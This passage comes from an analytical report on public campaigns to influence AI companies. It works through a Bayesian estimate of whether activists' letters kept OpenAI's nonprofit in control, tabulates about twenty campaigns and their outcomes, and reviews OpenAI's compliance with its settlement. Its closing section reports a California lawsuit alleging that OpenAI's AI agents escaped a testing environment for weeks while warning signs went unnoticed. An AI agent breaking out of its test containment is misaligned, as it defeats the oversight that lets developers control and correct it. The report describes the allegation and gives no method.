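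Suppose a reversal within weeks of the letters had a 60% chance if the letters were needed and a 30% chance if they were not. Out of 100 imagined cases, the letters are needed in 40, and 24 of those include a quick reversal. They are not needed in the other 60, and 18 of those include one. The letters are therefore needed in 24 of the 42 cases with a quick reversal, or 57%.

The table repeats the calculation for three more pieces of evidence.

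| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the letters were needed | Chance if they were not | Updated chance that the letters were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 40% |
| OpenAI reversed its plan within weeks | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| OpenAI credited civic leaders | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| OpenAI was already considering special votes for the nonprofit in February | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| The change cost investors little | 40% | 80% | 21% |

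Together, the four pieces of evidence give the letters about a fifth of the credit and put the chance that OpenAI would have kept nonprofit control anyway at 79%. The first two alone would give the letters most of the credit. The fourth rests partly on statements in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said that investors were happy to keep funding the company. The plan also left OpenAI free to seek a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

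The result depends heavily on the starting point. A 20% starting chance that the letters were needed falls to 9%, and a 60% chance falls to 38%. The last two pieces of evidence also overlap, since both suggest that nonprofit control suited OpenAI. Without the final one, the result is 35%.

Campaigners have a better claim to the settlement's safety clause. Befani's example starts with a 50% chance of influence and assumes that identical text appears half the time if there was influence and 5% to 15% of the time if there was none. Finding such text then raises the chance of influence to between 77% and 91%. OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence, because it is narrower than the one Not For Private Gain requested, and Jennings says that from the start she wanted the mission to come first. If the chance of getting such a clause without the campaigners was 30%, and Befani's other figures are kept,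 the chance that they influenced it is 63%.

### The AI campaigns compared

The table covers the main AI campaigns. Levels refer to the five-level scale, from words (1) to lasting conduct (5). "Unverified conduct" means a company acted but no outsider has fully checked what it did. Confidence is a judgement of the probability that the company would not have made the concession without the campaign. High means above about 75%, moderate means 40% to 75%, and low means below 40%.

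| Campaign | Ask | Granted | Level | Rival causes | Confidence | Still holds in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and all military work | Contract not renewed; pledge on weapons and surveillance | 2 | None obvious | High | No, Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Google and Amazon staff on Project Nimbus, from 2021 | End the contract | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
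| Former OpenAI staff on exit terms, 2024 | Freedom to criticise | Release from most promises not to criticise; equity safe | 3 | Need to recruit | High, mainly through the press | No known reversal |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Protection for people who warn of risks | Longer whistleblowing policy at OpenAI | 2 | SB 53, earlier press exposure | Low | Yes, but no right to go to the press |
| Not For Private Gain, 2025 | Keep nonprofit control and put the mission first | Nonprofit appoints directors; mission comes first on safety | 3 | Attorneys general, Musk, low cost | Low for control, moderate for the safety clause | Yes, on paper |
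| California charities on OpenAI, 2025 | Move the nonprofit's wealth to independent charities | Nothing; OpenAI's own nonprofit got a larger stake | – | – | – | – |
| No Azure for Apartheid, 2025 | End work for the Israeli military | Some services to one unit cut off | Unverified conduct | The Guardian's investigation | Moderate | No known reversal |
| GPT-4o users, 2025 | Bring the model back | Restored for subscribers | 4 | None obvious | High | No, retired in 2026 |
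| PauseAI UK and parliamentarians, 2025 | Timely safety reports and named testers | Three testers named; results published with Gemini 3 | Unverified conduct | Press, new laws | Moderate for the first names, low for the rest | Partly |
| Families and officials on children's chatbots, 2024–25 | Protect children | New limits at Meta and Character.AI | 2 | Press, federal inquiries | Moderate | No known reversal |
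| Complaints about Grok, 2025–26 | Stop sexualised images of real people | Limits on image tools | Unverified conduct | Press, regulators acting unprompted | Low for advocacy groups | Disputed in court |
| UltraViolet on app stores, 2026 | Remove X and Grok | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Google staff letter, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI tightened surveillance terms but kept its deal | 3, though the terms restrict the Pentagon | Lawyers, lost users, Anthropic's example | Moderate | No known change |
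| QuitGPT, 2026 | End political donations; refuse surveillance and weapons uses | The same surveillance terms | 3, as above | OpenAI's staff and the causes above | Low | No known change |
| The Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Follow OpenAI's safety framework | Nothing; OpenAI denied a breach | – | – | – | – |
| Google staff letters and union drive, 2026 | Refuse military work; recognise unions | Talks about recognition only | – | – | – | Ballot request pending |
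| Google researchers on lifelong gag clause, 2026 | End the clause | Promise not to enforce it against former staff who criticise Google | 1 | Need to recruit | Moderate | Yes, after a month |
| *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Ways to slow AI research | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | 4 at Anthropic; less than promised at OpenAI | Hugging Face attack, existing plans | Low | Yes, but very recent |
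| Hunger strikes and marches, 2025–26 | Stop developing frontier AI | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| Shareholder proposals, 2024–26 | Reports on AI risks; stronger board oversight | Possibly a risk committee at Alphabet | 2 | Alphabet's own plans | Low | No known change |
| Local groups on data centres, 2025–26 | Stop particular projects | Dozens cancelled | 4 | Shortages of power and equipment | Moderate | Yes, but developers can build elsewhere |

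### How OpenAI's settlement has held up

OpenAI has met at least one of the settlement's deadlines. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the settlement required a second. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the settlement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Two bank executives who became directors in July joined both boards.

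The critics also question whether the company's directors are independent. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. OpenAI's lawyers had listed D'Angelo as independent in their May 2025 letter to Bonta. The board decides who counts as independent, so the contract might not breach the settlement.

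The attack on Hugging Face raised doubts about the safety terms. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California has sued the company and its nonprofit. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The allegations do not establish what members of the nonprofit's safety committee knew, but if true, they show that the committee's oversight failed to prevent a serious lapse.

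Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which he could have used against a company that had never signed a settlement, so the case may show little about whether the terms campaigners helped shape are enforceable.
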